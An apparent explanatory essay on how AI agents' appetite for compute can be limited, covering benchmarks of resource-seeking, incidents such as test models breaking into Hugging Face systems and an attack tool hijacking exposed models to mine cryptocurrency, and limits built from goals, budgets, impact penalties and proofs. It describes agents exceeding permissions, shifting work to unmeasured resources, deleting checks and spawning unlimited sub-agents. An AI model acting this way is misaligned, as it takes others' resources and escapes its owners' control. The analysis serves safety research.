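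These results mostly come from one language model judging what another writes in response to a scenario. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools, though they can show how readily it brings up copying itself.

Jakub Hoscilowicz used the same benchmark in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) to test how easily a prompt can change the result. He ended each prompt with a short passage that either encouraged or discouraged instrumental behaviour. A 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 showed the behaviour in 81.69% of cases with the encouraging passage and 2.82% with the discouraging one.

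A few lines of text had a very large effect, so a model's tendency to seek resources is hard to treat as a fixed quantity. This helps an operator who writes the prompt, but it is a risk if somebody else can add to the prompt. Hoscilowicz also found that, with the discouraging passage, the larger model did slightly better than a smaller one, which scored 4.23%. The gap may be a single failure, since the percentages match two failures in 71 scenarios for the larger model and three for the smaller.

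None of these tests measures an agent's demand for compute, meaning how much it would request at different prices and how that changes as its task nears completion. Measuring it would not be hard. An experimenter could give an agent a job that one server can finish, let it request more compute at a stated price, and record what it does when the price rises, when the deadline moves, and when the job is done. The most worrying result would be requests that continued after the job was finished. The theorems about most reward functions can't be used to predict whether a given agent would make such requests.

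### Using other people's machines

In the most serious incident so far, in July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) summarises OpenAI's preliminary account, in which the models became "hyperfocused" on an internal test of hacking ability and went to extreme lengths to get the solution. In doing so they "spent a substantial amount of inference compute", which is the compute a model uses while it runs.

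METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring worked, and less in stealing the answers. Either way, they were after information. They entered machines they had no permission to use, so this was certainly taking, but they used compute to get there, and the published explanations don't describe them as looking for more of it. If extra processing power had raised the score, the same willingness to use other people's systems might have led them to take compute.

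In October 2026, Symantec's security researchers described an agent whose operators had put its goals in writing. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the tool looks for language models that their owners have left open to the internet and has one of them plan and direct its attacks. The operators instruct the model to find new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps and without asking a person for approval.

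This agent takes compute in two forms. It plans with a borrowed model, whose owner loses processing time or pays fees per token. Its miners then use other victims' processors. Security researchers call the hijacking of a model LLMjacking. It also hides the operators' identity and protects them from the account bans that a provider would impose for abuse.

The language model in this operation has shown no sign of seeking compute for itself. The operators want the money, the tool's code finds the exposed models, and the model receives instructions that present the work as acceptable. ROME's team says nobody asked for mining in its case, whereas here the mining was part of the job. The victim's electricity bill and the traffic a firewall detects would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to see the instructions to tell them apart.

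Symantec obtained the instructions because the operators sent them to a decoy server that its researchers had set up to imitate an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the server received the agent's complete prompt and definitions for about 74 tools. A second request arrived a day later with a disguised script for installing mining software. The decoy did not execute the attackers' tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). It logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys. These requests suggest that many others are looking for free compute, but the captured prompt doesn't show how many models or machines this agent had taken over.

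## Limits written into the goal

A program's demand for computing resources comes from its goal, so the goal is a natural place to limit that demand. The owner could specify a more modest result, set a compute budget within the goal, or penalise the program for each unit of compute it uses or for gaining power. If the limit works, the program has no incentive to seek extra resources, whereas a program under a hard cap may still have one.

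### Why a modest goal can still demand everything

The route planner with the satiable goal buys 9.4 server-hours when an hour costs a thousandth of what a successful night is worth. If the price falls to a millionth of that value, it buys 19.4. Every further thousandfold drop adds about ten hours, so demand stays small at any price a cloud provider is likely to charge. But if server time is free, there is no best amount, because another hour always helps.

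In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the general problem infrastructure profusion. A program turns a large share of the resources within reach into machinery for a goal that seemed to need very little. His machine that keeps recounting its paperclips is an example. Bostrom thinks the recounting would never end because a program that weighs evidence sensibly never gives zero probability to having failed, since all its evidence comes through imperfect perception. The philosopher John Danaher quotes this reasoning in a summary that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published.

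Danaher considers two changes to the goal. The owner could accept a range, such as 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips, but the program could still doubt that its total falls inside the range. Or the owner could ask only for a 95% probability of success. Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the program would reach 95% in a way that people would find sensible. Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of this reply. It is weaker than the point about checking, because it shows only that an extravagant plan would meet the goal, not that the program would choose one.

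A deadline helps more. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile. The planner must deliver its routes by six in the morning, and if its goal covers only those routes, checking them at seven gains nothing. The deadline rules out accumulating servers for years, but it doesn't limit how many the planner rents at five o'clock. A planner that can spread its search over 10,000 machines may still try to rent all of them for an hour.

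### Programs that settle for good enough

A satisficer is a program that accepts any option above some threshold, while a maximiser looks for the best one. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer as an agent whose goal is met once its expected utility reaches a target. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and the target is 9, the agent can stop when it assigns a 90% probability to having made ten.

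Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily hit its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser with the same utility function does at least as well on average, because it never passes over a better option. If finding a good plan is hard and changing one line of code is easy, the satisficer can change the line and let the resulting maximiser do the planning.

A commenter on the post supplied a case where rewriting is the only solution. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. Sally knows that she would take the 9, since that meets her target, so before the toss she can expect only

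½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for the 10 and can expect 9. Committing to a whole strategy in advance would get her the same result without changing her code, but she would then already be acting as a maximiser.

Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer whose current plan meets the target has no reason to change anything. This objection holds despite Armstrong's inequality, which compares averages that no longer matter to the agent once both are high enough. His argument is strongest when the target is hard to reach or the agent can't work out in advance whether it will succeed.

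Another reply was to define the satisficer differently. Armstrong's version is satisfied by one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10. A more natural version counts at most 9 paperclips in each outcome before taking the average. It would reject the gamble and would have no reason to create a successor that accepted it. But this agent is a maximiser with a satiable goal, so it would still keep recounting its paperclips if using more compute had no downside.

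Armstrong's version has a simpler defect as a limit on compute. If the company asks the planner for at least a 99% chance of success, seven server-hours are enough, since the chance of failure is then 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. Seven thousand server-hours also meet the target, and the planner has no reason to prefer the smaller number unless it also counts server-hours against a plan.

### Charging the program for compute

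The company can include that cost in the goal by subtracting a price for each server-hour from the value of the night's routes. The planner then follows the buying rule. For a satiable goal, charging the real price is usually enough, because the planner won't spend more than a successful night is worth, even if it rewrites itself or doubts its routes.

An open-ended goal needs a much higher price. The planner whose result grows as the square root of its computing buys 250,000 hours at $1 each. To hold it to ten hours, the company must set the price in the planner's goal at about $158 per hour, regardless of what the provider charges. If the planner then rewrites itself to be twice as efficient, it will buy 20 hours at that price, and the company would have to raise the price to about $224 to bring it back to ten. If the rewrite happens overnight, no one will make that change unless other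 software is watching for it.

Charging for computing also requires a figure for what the result is worth. A company may not know whether a slightly shorter set of routes is worth $5 or $500, but it probably knows that it doesn't want to pay for more than 20 server-hours a night.

### A budget as a constraint

Researchers in reinforcement learning express a budget with a constrained Markov decision process. This adds a cost to the usual model of states, actions and rewards, and the agent looks for the behaviour that solves

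maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ B,

where E is the average over chance events and B is the budget. With B = 20 server-hours, the planner may use the first 20 hours freely, but no improvement in the routes justifies an average of 21.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) says that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but are otherwise too inflexible. For example, an agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette, even when asked. Compute is one of the easier cases because the owner can state the limit as a number, but a strict limit is still inflexible. If snow closes half the roads and a planner needs 21 hours to find any workable routes, a limit of 20 hours means it delivers none.

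The standard constraint limits only average use, so a planner with an average budget of 20 hours a night may use none for 99 nights and 2,000 on the hundredth. Diminishing returns would normally discourage this, since the first hour of a night does more good than the thousandth. But if some problem can be solved only by a 2,000-hour search, saving up for it is the best use of the budget.

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead limits how often the total cost may exceed a threshold. The company could require the planner to stay within 20 hours on 99% of nights. This prevents frequent overruns but doesn't limit usage on the other 1% of nights, so the company would also need a ceiling that applies every night.

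There is a further gap between writing the constraint and training an agent to obey it. A common training method turns the budget into a price, raising the price while the agent uses too much and lowering it while the agent uses too little. For the satiable planner and a budget of five hours, the price settles at about $22 per hour, which is the marginal value of the fifth hour. Suppose the agent has learned to act on that price, and the price no longer adjusts after training. On a snowy night when each hour achieves half as much as usual, the planner buys

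log₂(16) / 0.5 = 8 hours,

which is three over its budget. The agent kept to five hours in training because five was the best amount under training conditions.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 12* proposed a limit on the energy an AI may spend, written into its utility function and covering all activity under its control. The commenter preferred limiting the total to limiting the rate, because a rate limit seemed more likely to go wrong, but expected only modest safety from either. A program's own processes are easy to count, but a limit on all activity under its control must also cover the work it causes elsewhere, which is hard to count.

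### Choosing among things a person might do

A quantilizer limits the search for good actions, so it needs no list of harms to avoid. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016), which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A designer first chooses a base distribution, for example the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The program sorts these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the best tenth when q = 0.1.

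The rule can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If D(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer does, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding up gives a bound on the average cost:

E_Q[cost] ≤ E_D[cost]/q.

The proof requires only that no cost is negative, so the bound holds even for costs that nobody thought of. Suppose the company's engineers use an average of 12 server-hours when they plan routes by hand. A 0.1-quantilizer that learns from them uses at most 120 on average, even though its goal doesn't include server use. If an engineer would rent 5,000 servers on one night in 10,000, a maximiser that ranks this plan highest chooses it every night, while the 0.1-quantilizer chooses it on at most one night in 1,000 and a 0.01-quantilizer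 on at most one in 100.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines when the guarantee holds by splitting the designer's true aim into the part written into the program's goal and the part left out. The guarantee needs demonstrations that do reasonably well on the missing part and a limit on how good that part can be. If the designer left out the cloud bill, the second condition is met, because the bill can't fall below zero. If the missing part can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, large gains in some demonstrations may offset large losses in others when they are averaged. A quantilizer might then keep the losses and drop the gains, and only plain imitation retains a guarantee.

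Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, while the true aim was to move along and stay upright. A maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers achieved more of the true aim than maximisers in all three tasks. They did clearly better than simple imitation of the human players only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The tests are small and none of them measured compute, but they suggest that quantilizing is better at preventing extreme behaviour than at improving on people.

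The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan takes five unusual steps, each with a one-in-100 chance under the base distribution. If the steps are independent, a person would take all five with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. A program that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each step separately may take them with a probability as high as 10⁻⁵, 100,000 times the human rate. Treating the whole plan as a single action limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the designer then needs a realistic distribution over whole plans.

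How well a quantilizer limits demand therefore depends on its base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the decision rules in their work on retargetability, using a base distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely. With the four endings of the server example and q = ½, such a quantilizer picks at random between the two it ranks highest. In 12 of the 24 rankings it is certain to rent the server, and in the other 12 it is equally likely to rent or decline. Randomness alone does not reduce demand. Demand falls when the base distribution reflects what people do, because people rarely do extravagant things with servers.

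MIRI also offers this as an answer to Armstrong. Becoming or building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if the base distribution assigns it very low probability. That condition may not hold for software. Engineers often write and run optimising programs, so handing a problem to a maximiser may be common in a distribution learned from their work.

In a related method, developers train a language model to earn higher rewards but penalise it for straying from a base model that predicts human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this constraint becomes unreliable when the base model only predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor is uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. A capable agent could bring about such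 a situation and then behave badly with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues think present systems are too weak to show the full effect, but they found some signs of it when they trained a language model.

### Penalising side effects and gained power

Impact penalties make the agent pay for changing the world more than its task requires. In the framework of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives

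r − β × d(s; s′)

at every step. Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the distance between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Relative reachability measures the distance by lost options. It calculates how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages the losses. Krakovna and colleagues designed it to penalize breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. Gains in reachability don't affect the penalty, so if the planner rents a thousand servers and makes no state harder to reach, the penalty is zero.

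Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed from this idea, also penalises gains. The designer picks a set of other goals and works out how well the agent could achieve each one. Any change in that ability, up or down, adds to the penalty. Suppose the planner's other goals are compressing an archive, forecasting traffic and redrawing a map. It could achieve 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on them with one server, but 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 with a hundred. The average change is 0.4, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, or $40 when a successful night is worth $1,000. If the extra servers would improve tonight's routes by only $10, the planner doesn't take them. Of the limits here, this one comes closest to penalising power directly, but it would also penalise a harmless rewrite that made the planner better at everything.

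The choice of baseline can produce strange incentives, as Krakovna and colleagues show with small grid worlds. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one grid, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person can't eat it. A planner with this penalty might try to stop the company from scrapping an old server.

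If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have anyway. Similarly, a planner rewarded for rescuing files from a failing disk might delete them afterwards.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and simulating what follows in each case. With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all of the researchers' tests. The researchers present this as a minimum requirement and say there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered.

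Because attainable utility makes a fresh comparison at each step, the planner would be penalised only once for renting a thousand servers and could then keep them without further penalty. It would also be discouraged from returning them, because that would reduce its ability to achieve the other goals, and attainable utility penalises reductions in that ability as well as increases.

### What the limit counts and who inherits it

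A price or budget covers only the use that somebody measures. If the planner pays for server-hours on the company's cloud account, it can send part of the work to a language model that charges per token, or to the accounts department's idle server. Measured use then falls, which makes the planner look more economical. The buying rule implies that it will shift as much work as it can to whatever its goal treats as free. The Codex customer reported the same kind of shift, in which an agent reached its subscription limit and carried on through a separate paid service.

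Another gap is that a limit on the planner may not carry over to its next version or to a sub-agent. One commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considered this the real danger. A satisficer could build a helper that gathers resources without limit, then reach its target and stop while the helper continues unsupervised. Impact penalties have a similar weakness if they measure only what the agent itself could achieve, because an agent can build a powerful sub-agent without becoming more powerful itself.

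The usual reply is that a program has a reason to pass on its goal, including any limit written into it, because a successor with a different goal would serve the present one badly. In the running example, this holds only if the planner's goal charges for its successors' computing as well as its own. At $1 per hour, the satiable planner expects a net value of about 0.989 from a night's work. Suppose it could write a successor that ignores the price and uses 1,000 server-hours. If the goal charges for those hours, they cost 1 and cancel the whole value of the routes, so the planner keeps the price in its successor's code. If the goal charges only for the planner's own process, the successor's hours are free and the expected value is almost exactly 1, so writing the successor is the better choice.

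The reply therefore holds when the limit is part of the final goal and covers the program and all its successors, and when the program can predict what its successor will do. It fails for Armstrong's satisficer, which ranks two successors equally if both reach the target, even if one uses far more resources. It also fails if the limit is only a check in the surrounding code, because a planner looking for ways to run faster might delete a check that has never stopped it. Proofs about successor versions could in principle prevent some of these failures, but putting a limit in the goal doesn't provide those proofs.

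Copying a limit exactly into each sub-agent can still fail to bound total use. If a planner has a budget of 20 hours of computing time and starts 50 sub-agents with the same code and budget, together they may use 1,000 hours without any of them exceeding its limit. To keep the total within 20 hours, the planner has to divide its budget along with the work. An agent built on a language model starts a sub-agent by writing it an instruction, and the sub-agent has no information about the budget unless the instruction includes it.

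### Language models with budgets

Developers have begun to train budgets into language models, mainly to save money. In *L1* (2025), Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a small reasoning model to use a requested number of tokens. Each training problem included a requested number, and the model earned a reward for a correct answer, minus a penalty that grew with the difference between that number and the tokens it used. The model missed the requested number by an average of about 3% on mathematics problems, and by 20% to 40% on other kinds of questions, which the training hadn't covered.

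The model complied well on familiar tasks and much less closely elsewhere, as the example of the snowy night would suggest. Its worst deviation could also be much larger than the average. Because the penalty applied in both directions, the model had as much reason to use up its tokens as to stay within them, so Aggarwal and Welleck trained another version that treats the number as a maximum. Neither version could obtain more compute by some other route, so the results measure only the model's control over the length of its answers. They don't show whether an agent with a cloud account would keep to a budget it was able to exceed.

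Agents that use tools can have trouble keeping track of their budget. *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Tengxiao Liu et al., 2025) found that giving web-search agents larger allowances of tool calls didn't by itself improve their results, because the agents weren't planning around what they had left. Adding a running count of the remaining calls helped them use the allowance better. This is mild evidence that today's agents don't automatically exploit whatever compute they can get, though telling an agent about its budget may increase what it uses.

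An agent can also be wrong about its budget. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept track of how much room remained in its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. The model tended to underestimate the room, so it sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished. Cognition responded by enabling a window of a million tokens but stopping the model at 200,000, without telling it about the lower limit. The model then worked as though it had plenty of space.

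## Proving a limit before the software runs

A limit in the goal can fail because the program mispredicts what its successor will do, and one in the surrounding code can fail because a later version deletes it. Proving before the software runs that the limit will hold would deal with both problems. Whether anyone can find such a proof depends on how the owner words the limit and how many different programs it has to cover.

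### Which limits a procedure can check

Some questions about resource use are decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer. For example, the owner can find out whether a program takes more than a million steps on a given input by running it with a counter and stopping it if it reaches step 1,000,001.

Memory needs one more idea, because a program can run forever in a small space. Suppose a program has 10 internal states and works on 20 memory cells, one at a time, each containing 0 or 1. Its configuration at any moment consists of its state, its position and the contents of the cells, so there are

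10 × 20 × 2²⁰ = 209,715,200

possible configurations. If the program takes in nothing from outside and does nothing at random, each configuration determines the next. After about 210 million steps, the program must have halted, asked for a twenty-first cell, or returned to an earlier configuration, in which case it will repeat the same loop forever. A laptop can find out which in seconds.

With 300 cells, there are about 6 × 10⁹³ configurations, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. The question is still decidable, but nobody could answer it this way. The method also answers the question for only one input at a time, and the delivery company's route planner gets new addresses every evening.

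No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its memory use ever stops growing. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure solves it in general. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever".

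For any program T and input I, we can write a program G that simulates T on I step by step and fills one new memory cell after each step. If T halts, G halts too and its memory use stops growing; otherwise, G fills cells forever. A procedure that could determine whether G's memory use ever stops growing could therefore determine whether T halts, which no procedure can do for every T and I.

Real computers have finite memory, so the counting method applies to them in principle. But they have far too many configurations to check, and a planner that can rent more servers has no fixed amount of memory.

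Even very small programs can be hard to analyse. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of busy beavers, programs that leave as many marks on an unlimited tape as any program of their size can before halting. Two researchers set the record for five internal states in 1989 with a program that leaves 4,098 marks and halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, about 40 other five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved in 2024 that the record can't be beaten. The program with 20 cells has twice as many internal states as these programs, but its fixed memory makes it easy to check.

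### The containment theorem and the overseer that refuses

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any person. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people, and otherwise lets it act.

Suppose a procedure could always decide whether running a given program would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program that runs another program, T, on an input, I, isolated from the world, and then does something harmful. The constructed program causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that no procedure can contain it. If the harmful step is replaced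 with "rent 5,000 servers", the same argument shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever rent 5,000 servers.

They also cite Rice's theorem, which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover memory use, because two programs that always give the same answers can use very different amounts of memory. Limits on resources therefore need a separate argument, like the one about G.

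The definition of containment requires an overseer to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The theorem shows that no overseer can do both, but it doesn't rule out an overseer that refuses whatever it can't verify. For example, the company could spend an hour trying to prove that a new version of the planner keeps within 20 server-hours a night, and reject the version if it finds no proof. If its proofs are sound, the company never accepts a version that breaks the limit.

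This overseer will unavoidably also reject some versions that would have kept the limit. An overseer that always answered and never wrongly accepted or rejected a version would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The cost of a wrong rejection depends on the planner's goal. If the rejected version would have doubled the planner's efficiency, rejecting it costs about $5 a night for the planner with the satiable goal but $250,000 a night for the square-root planner, which gives a company a strong incentive to relax the rule.

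Alfonseca and colleagues consider this approach and reject it. They argue that verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, but that a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. People would want it to help with epidemics and climate change, and those problems don't fit the restrictions. Their objection concerns how much useful work is lost by refusing programs that can't be verified, and that loss may well be too great if the overseer has to rule out every kind of harm.

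A limit on compute is much narrower, and an engineer can build a program to stay within it. The engineer can run any planner, however complicated, inside a second program that counts server-hours and shuts the planner down at 20. A proof about the short outer program is then enough to bound the compute both use, provided that the planner can't alter the counter or get compute elsewhere. The halting problem makes it impossible to analyse every possible program, but engineers can still write programs with a known limit. However, the outer program may shut the planner down with half the routes unfinished.

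### Code that arrives with a proof

Proving a limit is harder for a program that rewrites itself because, as Yampolskiy points out, a proof of safety applies only to particular source code. If the planner replaces its search method, a proof that the old method finishes within 20 server-hours no longer applies. Somebody has to prove the limit again after every rewrite. Yampolskiy suspects that this may be easier for slightly modified code than for a completely new program.

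One remedy is to make whoever writes the new code supply the proof. Necula and Lee proposed this for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) and called it proof-carrying code. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and a program from an untrusted source must come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Their *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (1998) extended the policies to bounds on resource use.

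Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes how one version of the system checks a program. One component scans the program for instructions that could break the policy, such as writes to memory. For each one, it works out a logical formula that must be true for the instruction to be safe at that point. A second component then looks for a proof of the formula in the data attached to the program and checks it line by line. If any proof is missing or wrong, the host rejects the program. A policy for a full programming language can need hundreds of proof rules, and the version for Java used about 150.

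Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is quick. *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices* (Aspinall, Gilmore and colleagues, 2005) compares this to a Rubik's cube, where anyone can see at a glance whether a solution works. Because the host can check the proof itself, it doesn't need to trust the program's author, which is useful when the author is an earlier version of the same program. It still has to trust the proof checker, the logic and the machine that runs the code.

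It also has to ask for the right proof. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay on how AI agents could safely exchange code, warns that a proof is only as good as the theorem it proves. A proof that the planner's process stays within 16 gigabytes would not prevent it from starting a hundred other processes. To bound total use, the theorem must cover the planner's whole lineage.

### Finding the bound automatically

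For some programs, software can work out the bound and the proof without human help. Aspinall and colleagues did this for memory, in a project aimed at phones and smart cards. Their system gives each function a type that records how many memory cells the function needs for each item of data.

One of their examples reads a list of numbers as text, turns it into a list of integers and prints a sorted copy. In simplified form, let x be the number of free cells per entry that the program needs at the start, and y the number per entry that it still needs after building the list of integers. The sorted copy takes one cell per entry, so y ≥ 1. Building the list takes another cell per entry, so x ≥ 1 + y. The smallest solution is y = 1 and x = 2, so the program needs 2n cells for n numbers, or 2,000 for a thousand. Larger programs produce more inequalities of the same kind, and a computer can solve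 them efficiently.

The host can then set aside 2n cells before the program starts, certain that the program will never need more. Gilmore and Prowse's prototype, described in *Proof-carrying Bytecode*, checks the proof after a download and blocks the program if it doesn't meet the owner's resource policy. Aspinall and colleagues prefer this to the usual practice of monitoring a program and stopping it when it exceeds a limit, because monitoring also takes resources and stopping the program wastes the work it has already done.

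These guarantees come with restrictions. The programming language leaves out some complex features, and the compiler sometimes gives up speed for predictability. The analysis also finds only bounds that grow in proportion to the data. A planner that stores the distance between every pair of 1,000 addresses needs 499,500 entries, and doubling the number of addresses roughly quadruples the number of entries. The host would have to refuse this planner, even though its memory use is predictable. Later systems, such as Resource Aware ML, can also find bounds that grow this way, but every automatic analysis fails to find a bound for some programs that have one.

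### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that writes its own proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the resources each operation uses, what is known about the environment, and the utility function. The searcher generates candidate rewrites and proofs until it proves that switching to one of the rewrites now would yield higher expected utility than keeping the present code. The program then switches to that rewrite.

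Software that keeps its present code can still find a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function.

A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Engineers adopt improvements based on tests every day, as do the self-improving coding agents built so far. Schmidhuber thinks the machine's restriction shouldn't worry anyone because people can't do much either if no proof exists, but that seems too pessimistic given these examples. Tests can't offer a guarantee, though. As *Formal Verification* explains, a proof can cover every situation a program might encounter.

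However, the proof guarantees only that a rewrite is useful, and a useful rewrite may need far more compute. If the utility function leaves out the cost of servers, a Gödel machine might prove that renting every available server is useful, and then rent them. To limit compute, the owner has to either include the limit in the utility function, which brings all the difficulties of putting limits in goals, or require a separate proof that each rewrite stays within the limit.

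### How each version passes the limit on

Suppose the company keeps a proof checker that the planner can't alter. The checker accepts a new version only if it comes with a proof that the version will use no more than its share of the server-hours left in the night's budget, and that it won't start any new code, including copies of itself, without submitting that code to the checker.

The company proves both claims for the original planner. A version that satisfies them can start only code that the checker has accepted, so every new version satisfies them too. By mathematical induction, the limit holds for the original planner and every later version. The checker must allot no more than the hours that remain, for the same reason that a planner must divide its budget among its sub-agents.

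Engineers have carried out an induction like this for compilers. In Structure and Guarantees' *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala considers a compiler that repeatedly compiles itself. If there is a proof that the compiler preserves the behaviour of any program it translates, that proof also covers the compiler's own code, so every later version is correct too. CakeML, a verified compiler, can already compile itself. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't, because it translates C programs but is written in another language.

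A theorem about behaviour usually covers a program's output but not its running time or memory use. The tenth version of a compiler could be correct and still need twice as much memory as the ninth. To bound resource use, the company would have to include a limit on it in the theorem that each version passes on to the next.

The proof must also cover the compiled code that runs. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could add a back door to other programs, and to later versions of itself, without leaving a trace in the source code of either. A proof about the planner's source code would not rule out such a change.

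### Löb's theorem

The induction works because the checker is separate from the planner and never changes. The induction is harder if the planner approves its own successors and they reason the same way it does.

Let T be the proof system that the planner uses. The successor will rent a server whenever it proves in T that the rental stays within the limit. Before installing the successor, the planner tries to prove that none of the successor's rentals will break the limit. It can prove that the successor will have a proof in T for each rental. But it must still show that if T proves a rental is within the limit, then the rental is within the limit.

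The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that blocks this step. For any consistent system T that includes enough arithmetic, and any statement φ,

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself. The planner can therefore take the missing step for a particular rental only if T already proves that the rental is within the limit. To get that proof, the planner would have to go through all the successor's future decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that makes better decisions. Adding the step to T as a general rule would be worse, because T would then prove every statement, including that 5,000 is less than 20.

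The outside checker avoids the problem because the company's engineers do the induction. They believe that whatever T proves is true, and T never has to prove this about itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a similar solution, in which the machine may rewrite only certain parts of its code. The new parts could prove theorems but not act on them. Both solutions require that some code never change, so a planner that found a faster way to check proofs couldn't use it.

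Another option is to give the planner a stronger system than its successor. If the planner's system contains T and a rule that whatever T proves is true, the planner can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only a version with a still weaker system. A planner that starts with 100 such rules, each added on top of the last, can begin a chain of 100 approvals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

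Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called the wider problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, in a 2015 paper of that name. Vinge had observed that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent mind will do. A program that builds a better successor must therefore trust it on general grounds, without knowing what it will decide. Researchers found constructions that let every version use the same proof system. In one, a number drops by one each time a version trusts its successor. The system's axioms don't specify the number's value, so no version can tell that it has reached zero.

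Trusting a successor too much can also cause problems. Yampolskiy lists the procrastination paradox as an obstacle to self-improvement. Suppose the planner must return its surplus servers at some point. If each version can prove that its successor will return them, it can leave the job to that successor, and the servers are never returned. A construction that gets around Löb's theorem must also block this reasoning.

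The work on Vingean reflection made the obstacle precise and found partial solutions for toy agents that act only on proofs, but it didn't produce a method that a practical program could use. Some later work replaces certainty with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future probabilities, but it needs far too much computing time to be practical. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers reasoning from arguments weaker than proofs. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such reasoning, though nobody has yet worked out in detail how a program would carry it out.

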